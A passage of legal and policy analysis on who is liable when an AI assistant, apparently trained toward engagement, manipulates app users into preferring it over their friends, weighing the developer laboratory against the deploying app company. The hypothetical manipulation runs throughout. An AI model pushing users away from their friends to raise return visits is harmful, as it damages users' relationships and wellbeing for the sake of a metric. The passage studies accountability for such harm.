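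The laboratory could also be the guilty company. If it secretly trained the model to separate people from their friends and licensed it to an unsuspecting app company, the app company would be in the position of the nurse with the laudanum. Innocent agency fits the app company better than it fits the assistant, because the app company consists of people who could have had a guilty mind but didn't.

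A third arrangement makes it harder to say who chose the engagement objective. The app company might send its conversations and figures on return visits back to the laboratory, which trains its next model on whatever its customers' data reward. The laboratory would then be training for return visits even if nobody there had decided to. Its engineers did decide to train on the data, though, and they could find out what the data reward. Until somebody checked, they would be in the same position as Firm 1.

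Substitution works better when different companies develop and deploy a system, because it can give each of them a duty. Ayres and Balkin say a company's duty should depend on its role in producing the system. Gervais and Nay likewise distinguish developers, who shape the training and objectives, from deployers, who control the setting and safeguards. The EU's ban covers both putting a manipulative system on the market and using one, so neither company can escape it just by blaming the other.

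It can still be unclear who should have discovered the problem. Suppose that 10% of the app's users originally preferred the assistant to a friend. The share would rise to 11% with the laboratory's model and a neutral way of choosing settings, or with a blander model and the 30-day metric. The laboratory's model and the metric together raise it to 16%. The laboratory couldn't have found most of this effect by testing its model alone, and the app company couldn't have found it by reading the laboratory's report. The app company is better placed to run the survey because only it has the users. The laboratory is better placed to build a filter and tell its customers what the filter is for.
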